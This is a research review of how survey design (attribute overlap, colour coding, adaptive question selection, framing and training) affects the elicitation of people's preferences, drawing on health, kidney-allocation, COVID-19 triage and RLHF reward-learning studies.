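Jonker, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute level overlap (and color coding) can reduce task complexity*, tested overlap on 3,320 Dutch adults. Each of the 21 questions asked which of two health states was better. Five features described each state (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety), with five levels from no problems to the most severe. The researchers deliberately made the task hard so that there was room for improvement.

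Each person saw one of five versions, assigned at random. In the versions with overlap, the two states had the same level on three of the five features. Some versions also used colour, either shades of purple that got darker as the problem got worse, or a different background for the rows where the states differed.

| Overlap | Colour | Quit during the choices | "I could easily choose" (1 to 7) | Choice consistency, relative to the first version |
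|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 13.7% | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| No | Purple shades | 9.8% | 4.1 | 1.01 |
| Yes | None | 9.6% | 4.4 | 1.33 |
| Yes | Differences highlighted | 8.2% | 4.2 | 1.64 |
| Yes | Purple shades | 7.3% | 4.4 | 1.67 |

Purple shading alone kept more people in the survey but didn't improve consistency, while combining it with overlap helped a lot. Highlighting worked almost as well, even though it doesn't indicate which level is better, so colour probably helps mainly by showing people which rows they can skip.

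With two of five features differing, the break-even point is √2.5, or about 1.58. By this rough calculation, overlap without colour reduced the information in each answer to 0.4 × 1.33² = 0.71 times that in the first version. Overlap with purple shading increased it slightly, to 0.4 × 1.67² = 1.11 times. The true figures will differ somewhat because Jonker and colleagues optimised both designs for weights well away from zero. They suspect that fixing three of the five features was more than ideal.

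Besides the gain in information per answer, keeping more respondents makes the sample more representative. In the first version, 55% of the people who quit during the choices had a low level of education, compared with 32% of those who finished. Asking the remaining respondents more questions would not correct this imbalance.

The formats also changed the weights. People usually pay most attention to the first and last features in a table, and overlap reduced this tendency. Purple shading widened the gap between "slight" and "moderate" problems, which are hard to tell apart in Dutch, and Jonker and colleagues consider that an improvement. Highlighting shifted weight from the moderate levels to the extreme ones, which is harder to defend. Shading has a drawback in a survey about values, because the designer has to decide which levels are worse. Shading "no dependants" darker than "two dependants"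 would suggest an answer to the respondent.

### Ignored features

A companion paper on the same kind of five-version trial, *The Effect of Level Overlap and Color Coding on Attribute Non-attendance* (Jonker, Donkers and colleagues, 2017), estimated that people took into account an average of two of the five features without overlap or colour coding, three with either one, and four with both.

These numbers come from a statistical model of the choices, and it can be hard to tell from such a model whether someone ignored a feature or gave it a very small weight. Colour alone also got people to use another feature without making them more consistent, which is a little odd. Perhaps using more features made the choices harder, which cancelled out the benefit of a clearer layout.

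Overlap directly reduces this problem. When both patients would gain the same number of life-years, someone who looks only at life-years can't choose between them and has to consider something else.

### Trials that found little or no gain

Maddala, Phillips and Johnson (2003), in *An experiment on simplifying conjoint analysis designs for measuring preferences*, surveyed 353 people about HIV tests with six features. They compared designs with more and less overlap (features that are the same in both options) and found no significant gain from more overlap. Johnson, Ozdemir and Phillips (2010), in *Effects of simplifying choice tasks on estimates of taste heterogeneity*, also studied HIV testing, at four sites in San Francisco, and concluded that the statistical advantage of little overlap outweighed any extra error in the answers.

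We can check the break-even rule directly against a larger experiment. In *Overlap and the Efficiency of Discrete-Choice Experiments*, Bridges, Prior and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,546 US adults about taking part in genetic research. Each person answered nine questions, and the options had six features with three levels each. One design used all nine possible pairings of a feature's levels, so the options matched on any given feature a third of the time. The other left out the matching pairs. By the rule above, the first design provides two thirds as much information as the second, and Bridges and colleagues calculated 66.6%. For the first design to break even, consistency had to rise by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.22. The estimated factor was 1.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.18, and the design without overlap turned out to be 1.21 times as efficient.

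These results are broadly compatible with the Dutch trial, where overlap without colour also fell short of the break-even point despite a much larger rise in consistency. The rise was probably larger there because the questions were harder to begin with and all had three matching features. Jonker and colleagues say that the 2003 experiment used only minimal overlap. Its sample may also have been too small to detect a modest gain. If the 353 people were split evenly and answered about as many questions as in the genetics survey, the confidence interval for consistency would have extended nearly 20% on either side of the estimate. A 6% rise could easily have gone undetected, but a 33% rise probably wouldn't have.

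Overlap is most useful when a survey has many features, some respondents would otherwise quit or ignore most of the table, and the layout makes the matching rows obvious. For a short survey with three or four simple features, it may just make each answer less informative.

Recent health surveys often follow this advice. *Public preferences for policies promoting a healthy diet* kept three of seven features the same in every question and used purple shading. Others leave some features out of each question. In *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments*, the researchers planned to show only 4 of 14 at a time. This brings back the omitted-feature problem, because respondents may guess the missing features. *Analysis of patients preferences in type 2 diabetes mellitus second-line drug treatment* instead compared treatments on five of eight features in each question, and a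 note above the question gave the other three the same level for every treatment, such as a 0% risk of stroke. This prevents guessing, but if people care more about nausea when they also face a risk of stroke, the survey won't detect it.

### Shortcuts people use

When many features conflict, people often stop weighing them all. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Each person judged three pairs of patients and explained their choices. In the first pair, the patients differed on only two features that the participant had already called relevant, and each feature favoured a different patient. The other two pairs, taken from Boerstler and colleagues' survey, were the same for everyone and differed on more features. Many people in that survey had found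 them difficult.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed the numbers. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many. One of them explained that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether one child or two might lose a parent. Some considered waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average.

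Several participants ignored small differences between patients. One disregarded a two-year gap in waiting time and chose by life-years. Others used a single feature to decide hard cases. One participant who was stuck on the third pair went with life-years, while another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and picked the patient who had waited longer. A few counted points. One gave three points to the first patient and two to the second, but then added that dependants and life-years mattered more, which is closer to weighing features than counting them.

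People's explanations may not match how they decided, and there were only three pairs. When Keswani and colleagues described five decision strategies to participants, many said that assigning weights was closest to their own, but none of those asked could give exact weights.

### How a weighted sum gets them wrong

Suppose having any dependants adds 1 to a patient's score and a second dependant adds nothing. If a survey compares patients with 0, 1 and 2 dependants, with each pairing equally common and all else equal, the best-fitting weight is about 0.49 per dependant. The fitted model predicts a 62% chance that a patient with one dependant is chosen over a patient with none, but the true chance is 73%. It also predicts 62% for two dependants against one, where the true chance is 50%.

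Single-feature rules cause errors that are harder to see. Suppose someone always picks the patient with more life-years and considers waiting time only to break ties. If patients in the survey differ by either zero or at least 5 life-years, and by at most 6 years of waiting, any model in which a life-year counts for more than 1.2 years of waiting predicts every answer correctly. The fitted model might use a ratio of 2. If a hospital then has to choose between a patient who would gain one more life-year and a patient who has waited six years longer, the model will wrongly predict that the person would pick the second.

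This person uses waiting time only to break ties in life-years, so the survey can show that waiting time matters only if some pairs of options overlap on life-years. But a weighted sum then allows waiting time to outweigh life-years.

Someone who counts, by contrast, ignores the size of each gap. If the designer doubled all the gaps in waiting time, that person would give the same answers, so the fitted weight per year would roughly halve.

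In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues use a more flexible model. It converts each level of a feature into points, adds up the points for each patient and compares the totals. The points can follow a curve or change at a threshold, and the points for one feature can depend on the level of another.

The new model barely improved prediction on Boerstler and colleagues' data from 55 people. Its held-out accuracy was 90% in both of the original studies, compared with 90% and 89% for the weighted sum. The gain was larger for five simulated respondents whose rules came from the interviews (89% compared with 85%). But the new model was more informative about individuals. For one participant, it showed that a first dependant mattered far more than a second, and that life-years counted only when a patient had no dependants.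 The weighted sum was nearly as accurate for this person (76% compared with 78%) but showed neither pattern.

The similar accuracy on real data is weak evidence that people weigh every feature. In the first of the two studies, every feature had three levels, so a straight line and a threshold could differ only at the middle level. In four other surveys, Ribeiro and colleagues also found signs that the design affects how often a single set of weights can explain all of a person's answers.

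Even the flexible model can't represent every shortcut, because it scores each patient separately. Counting how many features favor each patient, for example, requires comparing the patients feature by feature. The model beat the weighted sum for four of the five simulated respondents, and the exception was the one who only counted.

### Scenarios that reveal a shortcut

A designer can add a few questions in which a shortcut and a true weighing lead to different answers.

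| Shortcut | Scenarios | Answers from the shortcut | Answers from a weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One dependant against none, then two against one, with the patient who has fewer dependants always waiting one year longer | More dependants first, then the longer wait | The same choice both times |
| Ignoring small gaps | All three pairs of patients with 10 life-years and 5 years waited, 12 and 3, and 14 and 1 | A loop, if gaps of two years' waiting don't count but a gap of four decides | A consistent ranking |
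| Single feature | One more life-year against six more years waited | More life-years | The longer wait, unless a life-year counts for over six years of waiting |
| Counting | Patient A has waited one year longer and has one more dependant. Patient B gains 2 more life-years, then 20 more | A both times | B once the gap is large enough |

In the second row, someone who ignores two-year gaps in waiting picks the patient with 12 life-years over the one with 10, and the one with 14 over the one with 12. But the patients with 10 and 14 life-years differ by four years of waiting, so this person picks the one with 10. These choices form a loop, so no set of scores can reproduce all three.

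Random error makes some of these tests much better than others. Suppose the kidney respondent, who gives 0.2 to a life-year and 0.3 to a year waited, also gives 0.5 to a dependant. This respondent picks A only 4% of the time in the last counting question, so one answer is nearly enough to tell whether someone is counting. The loop test is far noisier, because someone who chose at random would produce a loop a quarter of the time, so the designer needs several versions with different numbers. In the threshold test, a gradual curve can also look like a threshold. Comparing two dependants with four helps tell them apart, because a person with a strict threshold will choose based on even a tiny advantage in another feature.

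Design software will rarely suggest the extreme questions, because a weighted-sum model predicts their answers with near certainty. The designer has to add them by hand.

It also matters why someone uses a shortcut. The participant who treated dependants as a yes-or-no matter gave a moral reason, so a model of that person's values should probably keep the threshold. The participant who fell back on life-years when stuck may just have wanted to finish a difficult question. To distinguish these motives, a survey can ask about the same trade-off twice, first with only two features differing and then with several. If someone considers waiting time when two features differ but ignores it when several do, the shortcut was probably a way to save effort. Cousins and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether an AI system should follow the way people actually decide or an idealised version of it.

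### How many questions people can answer

Overlap can help even when it doesn't make people's answers more consistent, if it lets them answer more questions. In the two-feature example, answering twice as many questions would make up for the lost information.

Jonker and colleagues found no sign of fatigue over 21 questions in any version, though a few background questions after the 7th and 14th choices may have given people a break. They did find a warm-up effect in the two versions without overlap, where consistency in the first three questions was 17% and 20% below the version's average. The versions with overlap had no such dip. The order of the choices was random, so the less consistent early answers did not all fall on the same scenarios.

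Other research also mostly finds that survey length does little harm. In Ribeiro and colleagues' review, the number of questions had either no effect or a small one, mainly on random error rather than on the weights. But in one set of surveys, the effect on what people would pay for a good was not significant in Australia, limited in Taiwan and fairly large in Chile. Studies may also miss some fatigue, because the most tired people can quit the survey.

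But in the Dutch trial, more than half of the 296 people who quit during the choices did so in the first three questions, so a much shorter survey would still have lost most of them. An earlier survey about the same health states had 28 questions, with overlap and purple shading, and lost only 1% of its respondents. Those respondents belonged to a scientific panel and earned several euros per survey, while people in the trial earned less than one euro. People also quit the heart-transplant survey early on, which suggests that they leave more because the questions are hard or dull than because there are too many.

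## Choosing each scenario from earlier answers

*Adaptive selection* uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next scenario, so that each person mostly gets questions whose answers are still in doubt. A fixed list gives everyone the same questions, even though a question weighing one life-year against six years of waiting, for example, reveals a lot about some respondents and almost nothing about others. An adaptive survey can therefore need many fewer questions. But it uses its model of the person both to interpret answers and to choose questions, so a mistake in the model can do more damage than in a fixed survey.

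### One update by hand

Most adaptive surveys repeat the same four steps:

1. Keep a list of the weights that the respondent might have, usually with a probability for each.
2. For every available pair of options, calculate how much the answer should narrow the list.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the probabilities and go back to step 2.

Suppose the learner in the kidney survey starts with only three possible kinds of respondent, all equally likely. The survey asks the original question, in which patient A would gain 10 more life-years and patient B has waited 4 years longer.

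| Kind of respondent | Weight per life-year | Weight per year waited | Chance of picking A | Probability before | Probability if the answer is A | Probability if the answer is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In between | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69% | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| Life-years first | 0.3 | 0.1 | 93% | 33% | 49% | 6% |
| Waiting first | 0.1 | 0.5 | 27% | 33% | 14% | 66% |

The learner updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies each one by the chance that this kind of respondent would give the answer it received, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the respondent first picks A, and the next question gives A 5 more life-years and B 6 more years of waiting. If the respondent then picks B, the probabilities become 48%, 27% and 25%. After these two answers, the "in between" respondent is the most likely, but not by enough for the learner to stop asking questions.

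The usual score for step 2 is the *information gain*. Write $Q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer, $w$ for the weights and $H$ for entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. Then

$$I(Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(a \mid Q, w)\big].$$

The first term is how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second is how unsure the learner would still be if it knew the weights, averaged over the weights it considers possible. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, meaning that the learner can't predict the answer but the respondent finds the question easy to answer. Here are three possible first questions for the same three kinds of respondent.

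| Question | Learner's uncertainty | Respondent's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gains 10 more life-years, B has waited 4 years longer | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 bits |
| A gains 1 more life-year, B has waited 1 year longer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 bits |
| A gains 10 more life-years, equal waits | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 bits |

The learner is least able to predict the answer to the second question, but only because everyone would be nearly tossing a coin.

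Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that a popular earlier method, *volume removal*, has this problem. It picks the question expected to eliminate the most candidate weights, and would pick the second question in the table. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. They also proved that a question with two identical options gets the best possible score under volume removal. The method had worked in practice only because the search for high-scoring questions usually got stuck on more useful ones.

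They then compared the two methods on people. Fifteen people judged simulated cars and ball-tossing robots, and 12 judged a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a mixed order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. In the two simulated settings, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

The same calculation can be used to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty for demands such as the respondent's time, and stop when no remaining question has an information gain above its penalty. Real surveys have far more than three candidate sets of weights, so the learner draws a random sample from the current distribution and averages over the sample.

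### Protecting the final recommendation

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights as equally worth removing. In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) argue that this is a poor use of questions when the aim is to recommend one policy. Their motivating case was the agency that allocates housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. Over 66,000 people were homeless there on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available in a year. Officials at the agency could choose between two policies but found it very hard to state all their preferences.

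Their *robust* criterion chooses the question that does most to raise the guaranteed quality of the recommendation:

$$\max_{Q}\;\min_{a}\;\max_{x}\;\min_{w \in W(Q,a)} w^{\top}x.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $W(Q,a)$ is the set of weights still possible after answer $a$. For each policy $x$, the learner finds the lowest score any of these weights would give, then recommends the policy whose lowest score is highest. It judges a question by the least helpful answer the respondent could give.

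Take three policies, with two features scaled from 0 to 1, and three possible sets of weights on life-years and fairness.

| Policy | Life-years | Fairness | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Y | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

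With no answers, the learner recommends Z, which guarantees 0.60. Suppose respondents make no errors. One question would separate the person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 from the other two, and the learner could then recommend Y or X and guarantee at least 0.76. A second question would separate the person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the rest. If the answer left the other two possible, the learner would still have to recommend Z, and the guarantee would stay at 0.60. The first question is therefore better under the robust criterion, even though both have the same information gain (0.92 bits) because each splits three equally likely candidates into one and two.

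A variant minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the scores of the recommended policy and the policy the person would have liked best. Vayanos and colleagues found that switching between the two versions changes which questions are best. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) uses a simpler method with the same aim. Comparing every pair of 15 alternatives takes 105 judgements, so the method re-ranks the alternatives after each answer and asks about the first pair in that order that hasn't been compared, starting with pairs that include the top-ranked alternative.

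These methods suit decisions where the options are known in advance. If the agency later adds a new policy, the answers may be of little use in evaluating it, because the questions covered only differences that mattered for the original options. Guarding against the worst case also gives unlikely weights as much influence as likely ones. This makes the method cautious, which is reasonable for a decision about housing or kidneys, where a badly wrong recommendation would do serious harm.

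### The COVID-19 study

Market researchers had already tried adaptive questions on real people, for products such as laptop bags and wine. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the robust method on a moral question: which patients should get a critical-care bed when COVID-19 has filled the hospital.

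The researchers randomly generated 25 policies that ranked patients by age and days waited, and simulated their results with British data from April to July 2020. They described each policy by 16 features: the life-years saved, the overall survival rate, the survival rate and the chance of getting a bed in each of six age groups, and two measures of how unequal survival and access were across the groups. Every option came from a simulated policy, so respondents judged only combinations of outcomes that a policy could produce.

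The study recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to imagine that they worked in a hospital in May 2020. Each person answered 10 adaptive questions and 10 random ones. Half started with the adaptive set, and everyone solved three short puzzles between the sets to clear their memory and catch bots. The adaptive method allowed for inconsistent answers by keeping any weights that fit the answers within a limit on total error. The researchers worked out its next question in advance for all 29,523 possible sequences of earlier answers, so no one had to wait.

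The learner then used the same worst-case rule to pick a policy based on each set of ten answers, so any difference between the two policies came from the questions. The 21st question asked the person to choose between them. Most studies of survey design lack such a direct test of decision quality.

After the researchers removed repeat attempts, bot-like answers and people who answered too fast, 193 respondents remained. Of these, 94 preferred the policy from the adaptive questions, 61 preferred the one from the random questions, and 38 were indifferent, in some cases because the two policies were the same. Among people with a preference, 61% chose the policy from the adaptive questions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 68%. Johnston and colleagues describe the advantage as 21%, which is the difference between the shares preferring each policy, before rounding. The guaranteed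 score was also higher with the adaptive questions (0.60 against 0.52), but this is weaker evidence because the method is built to maximise that score.

The result is encouraging, but it is hard to know how carefully people answered. They took 6.5 minutes on average to finish the questionnaire, which leaves under 19 seconds for each comparison, even if the instructions and puzzles took no time. Each comparison showed 28 numbers. The researchers kept anyone who spent at least 15 seconds on the first question and averaged at least 3 seconds on the rest. The result stayed significant when they raised these minimums to 30 and 5 seconds, but stricter minimums left too few people to test. Careless clicking would have pushed the final vote towards a tie, so it probably doesn't explain the adaptive method's lead. But hurried respondents may have looked at only one or two rows, and the adaptive method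 could have won by identifying those rows.

The learner also gave weights to two inequality measures that respondents never saw, because the researchers thought the measures were too hard to interpret. Respondents could notice from the visible rows that one age group did much worse than the others. But with only ten answers for 16 weights, the learner can't tell whether someone dislikes inequality or is concerned about, say, the oldest patients. Both sets of questions had this problem, so it casts more doubt on what the weights mean than on the comparison between the two sets.

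Adapting questions to each person helps only if people differ, and Johnston and colleagues point out that 128 of the 193 people gave a unique sequence of answers to the adaptive questions. This is weaker evidence of differences than it seems, because about 160 people would have had a unique sequence if everyone had picked one of the two policies at random each time. The study also compared adaptive questions only with random ones, so it can't show whether they beat a carefully designed fixed list, which would be simpler to run and would make different people's answers easier to compare.

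### When preferences move, the model is wrong or answers are noisy

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, warn against relying on adaptive selection for moral questions. They argue that it requires preferences that stay the same during the survey, a model that can represent them, and limited random error. The kidney studies give reasons to doubt all three. Besides the changed answers and shortcuts described earlier, many participants' fitted weights in Boerstler and colleagues' surveys shifted from one day's session to the next.

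Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents who answered up to 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features. They compared random questions with two adaptive methods. One maximised information gain, and the other chose the pair whose answer was most uncertain under the fitted model. Every method fitted a weighted sum of the features and used it to predict 1,000 new answers. Both adaptive methods beat random questions as long as a simulated respondent's preferences stayed stable.

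Then they changed the respondents' preferences partway through the survey. Some respondents began choosing by a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the information-gain method usually recovered and overtook random questions within another 10 to 20 questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. Random surveys also contained outdated answers, but those answers didn't affect which questions came next.

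Information gain lost most of its advantage when the learner had the wrong model of how respondents decide. When respondents followed a small decision tree, such as "prefer anyone over 50", information gain helped slightly if there were many features and not at all if there were few. It still helped when a few pairs of features interacted, but less as more pairs interacted or as respondents relied on more features that the learner couldn't see.

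Choosing questions by information gain beat choosing them at random, even with a lot of error, when respondents had stable weights and wavered on close calls. But it had almost no advantage at any level of noise when the weights themselves varied from question to question. The Bradley-Terry model assumes the first kind of noise, and real data may not show which kind is present because both appear as changed answers.

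These results come from simulated people, whose sudden, complete changes of mind are probably more extreme than those in a half-hour survey. Still, they show that adaptive selection is most fragile with many features and few questions, which is when designers most want to use it.

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, found a more serious problem with wrong models. They simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles. The learner assumed expected utility theory, the classical model of rational choice under risk, but the simulated people followed prospect theory, which describes real choices better. After 100 questions, adaptive selection had settled on a model that predicted choices across all 200 gambles less accurately than the model learned through random selection. When the simulated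 people followed expected utility theory, adaptive selection learned faster, and both methods ended up equally accurate.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. For that person, the first 10 life-years add 3 to a patient's score and the next 10 add only 1. A learner that assumes every year adds the same amount, and mostly asks about 0 against 10 years, will estimate 0.3 per year. It will then predict that this person picks 20 years over 10 in 95% of cases, when the true figure is 73%. Random questions would cover both halves of the range and give an estimate between 0.1 and 0.3. More answers from the same half won't correct the adaptive learner's estimate but will make it more confident, so a stopping rule based on information gain could end the survey too early.

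This result looks worse than Keswani and colleagues' result, perhaps because Sloman and colleagues asked twice as many questions and used a score that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In a short survey, the speed of adaptive selection may outweigh the bias.

Forcing people to answer can also make the model less accurate. Flanigan and Si simulated an information-gain survey of people torn between strong priorities. When the simulated people resolved the conflict by relying on one feature, leaning towards one side or guessing, some measures of accuracy fell a lot and others only modestly.

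### Making adaptive surveys sturdier

A learner can easily guard against mistaken answers by not treating any answer as final. Suppose the "in between" respondent from the first table picks B by mistake, which has a 31% chance under the model. A learner that deletes all weights that disagree with an answer, as the cutting step in the heart-transplant survey did, would permanently remove the true weights. Updating with Bayes' rule leaves them with a probability of 28%, which later answers can raise. If the learner assumes noisier answers, for instance by halving every score difference, the true weights keep a probability of 32%.

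A learner with a wrong model also benefits from assuming extra noise. In Sloman and colleagues' simplest simulations, where the learner fitted a straight line to a curve, assuming much noisier data removed the bias, and it reduced the bias in the gambling task. But the learner then updates less on each answer, so the survey needs more answers.

They also suggest mixing in exploratory questions. If a third of the questions are drawn at random from the cases that the system will face, the learner can't spend the whole survey on a narrow range of cases. The answers to these random questions can also show whether the model predicts well on questions it didn't choose.

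Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, build this idea into the choice of question. Their first method reduces a question's information gain if adding it would make the set of questions less like the cases of interest. Their second method also favours questions where correcting the learner's current error should offset the error built into the model. In three simulated tasks with a wrong model, the second method predicted best, ahead of random selection and pure information gain. Yet in two of them its questions were the least representative, so resemblance to the real cases can't be the only thing that matters. None of the tasks involved preferences (one was about when to take blood samples), and it is unclear whether the gains carry over to moral surveys.

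For unstable preferences, Keswani and colleagues propose dropping the first few answers or giving older ones less weight. The Dutch health survey supports this for difficult questions, since people answered the first three less consistently than the rest. Inconsistent early answers do more harm in an adaptive survey because they influence which questions come next, so it makes sense to start with practice questions that the algorithm ignores. Giving old answers less weight throughout is riskier because it wastes good data if the person's values haven't changed.

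They also suggest a broader model that allows interactions or decision trees. This addresses the problem directly, but a broader model requires more answers to fit, so adaptive selection saves fewer questions.

### Aiming questions at what was taught badly

When an adaptive survey starts from other evidence about the person, the quality of that evidence matters. In Merker and colleagues' robot study, the evidence is a set of demonstrations in which the teacher neglected some features. A standard learner starts from everything the demonstrations seem to show, including false impressions of the neglected features, and has to use its first questions to correct those errors.

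Their *informed prior* changes the learner's starting beliefs, as described earlier. The learner relies on the demonstrations only for the features that the teacher handled well, and treats all weights on the neglected features as equally plausible. For features that seem irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple on the table, it starts with weights close to zero. These features are identified by asking a language model about each feature ten times. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so choosing questions by ordinary information gain leads to questions about them.

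The simulations had two scenes, one with a robot arm carrying coffee and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. The researchers tested 20 combinations in which the teacher neglected one or two of the four relevant features, and measured the true reward of the movements the learner ranked highest. The informed prior outperformed the standard one by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. When the diagnosis was wrong and the learner discarded information about a well-taught feature, it started from a worse position and had to relearn that information.

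The user study tested both kinds of prior with and without a message naming the neglected feature. Twelve people each tried all four combinations, with ten questions on each of two tasks. In one task the earlier teaching had neglected the distance to a laptop, and in the other the distance to a person.

| | No message | Message naming the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prior | Workload 24.7, average rank 2.75 | Workload 17.6, average rank 2.17 |
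| Informed prior | Workload 25.1, average rank 3.00 | Workload 17.2, average rank 2.08 |

Workload is scored from 0 to 100, and a rank of 1 is the most preferred. The gains in the learned reward mentioned earlier were significant for the prior (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), the message (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001) and the extra benefit of combining them (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). The prior alone and the message alone gave about the same benefit. The message also made questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer. But it didn't significantly change whether people felt the questions covered what mattered, and the differences in rank could be due to chance.

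These are large effects for 12 people, but the setting was favourable. The learner and the message both used the correct list of neglected features, and a simulated teacher had given the demonstrations. More importantly for a values survey, the researchers supplied the goals. They told participants to keep the mug upright and close to the table and to stay away from the laptop and the person, then showed them three good examples. The study therefore measured how well people could pass on a reward the researchers had chosen, so it doesn't show how well the robot would learn participants' own preferences.

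### The cost of telling people where to look

A message that directs attention to one feature makes the answers less informative about trade-offs. Suppose a kidney survey asks people to focus on waiting time, and they do. Someone with weights of 0.2 per life-year and 0.3 per year waited will answer exactly like someone with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, even though in the original kidney question the first person picks patient A 69% of the time and the second 99%.

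The same problem appeared in Merker and colleagues' simulations. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, learning with messages improved quickly and then got worse as questions accumulated. The learner limits the overall size of the weights, so as the weight on the named feature grew, the others had to shrink, and no answers corrected the balance. With the standard prior, messages eventually led to worse results than no messages, even though they named the right features. Some participants noticed the difficulty too. One was unsure how far to put the named feature ahead of the rest, and another "liked balancing" the features personally. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the learner becomes more certain about the neglected features, but they haven't tested how people would react to instructions that change partway through.

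Asking people to focus on a particular feature carries a further risk when the survey is about their values. Someone who lets a robot swing a mug close to a bystander has almost certainly overlooked something, but someone who ignores how many dependants a patient has may believe that the number shouldn't count, as one interviewed participant did. The message "please focus on the number of dependants" implies that this view is an oversight, and may lead the person to give the number some weight just because it seems to be expected. A designer could check for this by presenting the same few trade-offs first without the message and later with it. If people's answers change, asking why would help to show whether the message reminded them of something they already cared about or persuaded them to care about it.

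## The question asked, the training given and the answers allowed

A message can change which features people look at, and the question above the options can change what they judge. Suppose a survey shows two short drives by a delivery van and asks which is better. One person may choose the drive that earned more points, and another the drive that a better driver would have made, even if both want the same things from a van. A learner with the wrong model of how they judge will then fit different weights to people with the same values.

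### Two ways to judge a drive

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this problem with a delivery game. A van moves around a map one square at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the game. Participants learn these values by playing, then compare pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

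Most research on learning rewards from such comparisons assumes that people judge a path by its *partial return*, the total reward collected along it. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge it by its *regret*, which is how much the path loses compared with perfect driving. Write $R(\sigma)$ for the partial return of path $\sigma$, and $V(s)$ for the most that a perfect driver could earn from square $s$ onwards. If every move has a certain result, then

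$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R(\sigma) + V(s_{\text{end}})\big].$$

Both models use the Bradley-Terry formula but put a different score difference into it:

$$d_{\text{partial return}} = R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2), \qquad d_{\text{regret}} = \text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1).$$

If the van starts five moves from the destination, a perfect driver would make four ordinary moves and then collect the 50 points, for a total of 46. One path goes three squares towards the destination, and the other goes three squares away and picks up a coin on the last square.

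| | Towards the destination | Away, to a coin |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −2 |
| Most the van can still earn | 49 | 43 |
| Best possible final score | 46 | 41 |
| Regret | 0 | 5 |

Someone who judges by partial return picks the path to the coin 73% of the time, while someone who judges by regret picks the path towards the destination 99% of the time.

Suppose the respondent judges by regret but the learner assumes partial return. Both paths have three moves, so under partial return they differ only in the coin. To fit the answers to this pair, the learner would have to give a coin a weight of −5 instead of 1, which would imply that the respondent dislikes coins.

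Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's real answers better than partial return did, and that rewards learned with the regret model led to better driving. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to find a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, while answers based on partial return may not be. The models also differ when luck affects the outcome. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can answer either way, and that training or the survey's interface could influence which they choose.

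### Showing the numbers, training people and changing the question

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first posted in 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the same game, trying three ways of getting people to answer according to a chosen preference model.

The most direct method was to show one group each path's partial return and another group each path's regret, without telling anyone to use the numbers. A control group saw only the paths. This couldn't be done in a real survey, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the survey is meant to uncover.

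Training is more practical. Participants learned to calculate one of the two measures, saw a worked example, and practised on pairs from other maps with feedback. They then judged 50 pairs. The question matched the training, so people trained on partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far". The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question's wording.

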